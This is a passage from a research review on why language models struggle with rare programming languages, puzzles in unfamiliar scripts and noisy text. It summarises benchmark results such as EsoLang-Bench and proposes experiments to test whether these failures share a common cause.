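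The filter may be too strict, though. GPT-5.5 probably tends to approve details that language models easily ignore, which are the least likely to cause errors. A second model judge kept 36% instead of 12%, with the same result, but it could share this bias. Few people would subtract the small kiwis. Human judges would be better at deciding which details are ambiguous.

### Programming languages that few people use

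Some programming languages exist mainly as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight commands, Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 problems in five such languages. The models received full documentation, and a program had to pass all six tests to count as a solution. The table gives the best result for any model with any of five prompting methods. The number of GitHub projects labelled with each language is a rough guide to how much training text exists for it.

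| Language | GitHub projects | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 scored 11.2% in Befunge-98 when it could see the output of its failed programs and revise them up to five times. In these languages, models solved only problems from the easiest quarter of the set. Three worked examples raised average accuracy by only 0.8 points.

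The Python result shows that the models could solve the problems, so their difficulty was in expressing the solutions. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 often wrote valid programs that computed the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs failed before they could run.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap partly to scarce training data and partly to the languages' deliberately awkward design. The table suggests that design matters a lot. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98, yet no model solved any problem in it. Shakespeare has the fewest projects but not the worst result. To isolate scarcity, researchers could invent a language that works like Python but has new keywords, or make models write Python with only the equivalents of Brainfuck's eight commands.

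An earlier study that Sharma and Chopra cite used languages derived from Python. In one of them, Pyth, worked examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples may help more when a rare language resembles one that the model already handles well.

### Puzzles in rare scripts

Text in a rare script is unfamiliar in both its characters and its content. *Reasoning Over the Glyphs* (Shih, Lin and Hsieh, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on puzzles from linguistics competitions for students. Malayalam, a major language of southern India, appeared either in its normal characters or as numbered placeholders, and the puzzle's logic was the same in both versions.

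All three models gave nearly perfect answers with normal characters but generally did much worse with placeholders. Claude recovered when it also received a picture showing which character each placeholder stood for. The models had probably used what they already knew of Malayalam instead of solving the puzzle from its clues. Gemini even used a grammatical term that didn't appear in the puzzle.

Meroitic, an ancient script with little text online, was hard in either form. Claude did best, correctly matching 6 of 12 pairs when given the real characters. Being able to encode a character is evidently not enough if the model has learned little about the language. However, the study used only five puzzles, and the Meroitic tasks differed from the Malayalam ones.

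### New mathematics

Models appear able to solve some open problems, which suggests that they don't fail at everything absent from their training data. Sharma and Chopra cite a January 2026 study by Feng and colleagues in which a Gemini system worked on 700 open conjectures from a list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced five solutions that seemed to be new and found existing solutions to eight more.

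A new proof differs from the training data in its conclusion and in how it combines ideas. But its notation, definitions and individual steps are usually familiar, and mathematicians or proof-checking programs can reject failed attempts. A Befunge-98 program for a simple task uses a common textbook algorithm but writes it in a rare notation. Calling both "out-of-distribution" hides this difference and makes the results seem contradictory.

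### Losing the input and favouring likely answers

Unreadable text causes problems at the input, either because letters are missing or because the model can't reconstruct the words in its early layers. When the task is rare or the answer is unlikely, the model can fully represent the request and still make a mistake afterwards.

Asking a model to restate the problem helps to show whether it failed to read the text or failed at the task itself. The Qwen model in Zhuo and colleagues' study could rarely copy a maths problem that had three invisible characters added per letter, so it had lost much of the text. GPT-4 could spell words almost perfectly but could not join their second letters into an acronym. A clean copy of the problem should help Qwen but not GPT-4, whose input was already clean.

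In Datta and colleagues' letter-counting models, the problem also arose after the input stage, when the last layers shifted towards a stock answer. Some of the sensitivity to prompt layout may arise in the same way.

Bayes' rule suggests that the two kinds of failure can add to each other. Noise makes the input a weaker guide to the right answer, so the general probability of each answer matters more. A model that can't clearly identify a misspelt word tends to replace it with a common one, which helps if the original word was common but causes an error if it was rare.

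### What would show a common cause

Researchers could test this by giving a model the same task on sentences with probable and improbable answers, each presented with and without typos. If noise makes the model favor likely answers more strongly, typos should reduce accuracy more when the answer is improbable. The questions would need to be moderately difficult, because typos can't lower accuracy much if the model already gets nearly everything wrong.

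Training experiments could help show whether trouble with unusual text and trouble with rare tasks share a cause. If extra practice at sorting words in reverse also helped a model read text with invisible characters, the two weaknesses would probably share a cause. If it helped only with sorting, separate causes would be more likely. A correlation across models would be much weaker evidence, because stronger models tend to be better at both reading typos and doing rare tasks.

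Researchers could also copy hidden states from one run of a model into another, as Busigin and Pinter did with split words. Copying the early states for a clean sentence into a run on its misspelt version should repair a reading failure. It should not help with a rare task written in clean text, because the early states are already sound. A change to the later layers that reduced both kinds of error without improving the model on ordinary questions would be the best evidence that they have a common cause.
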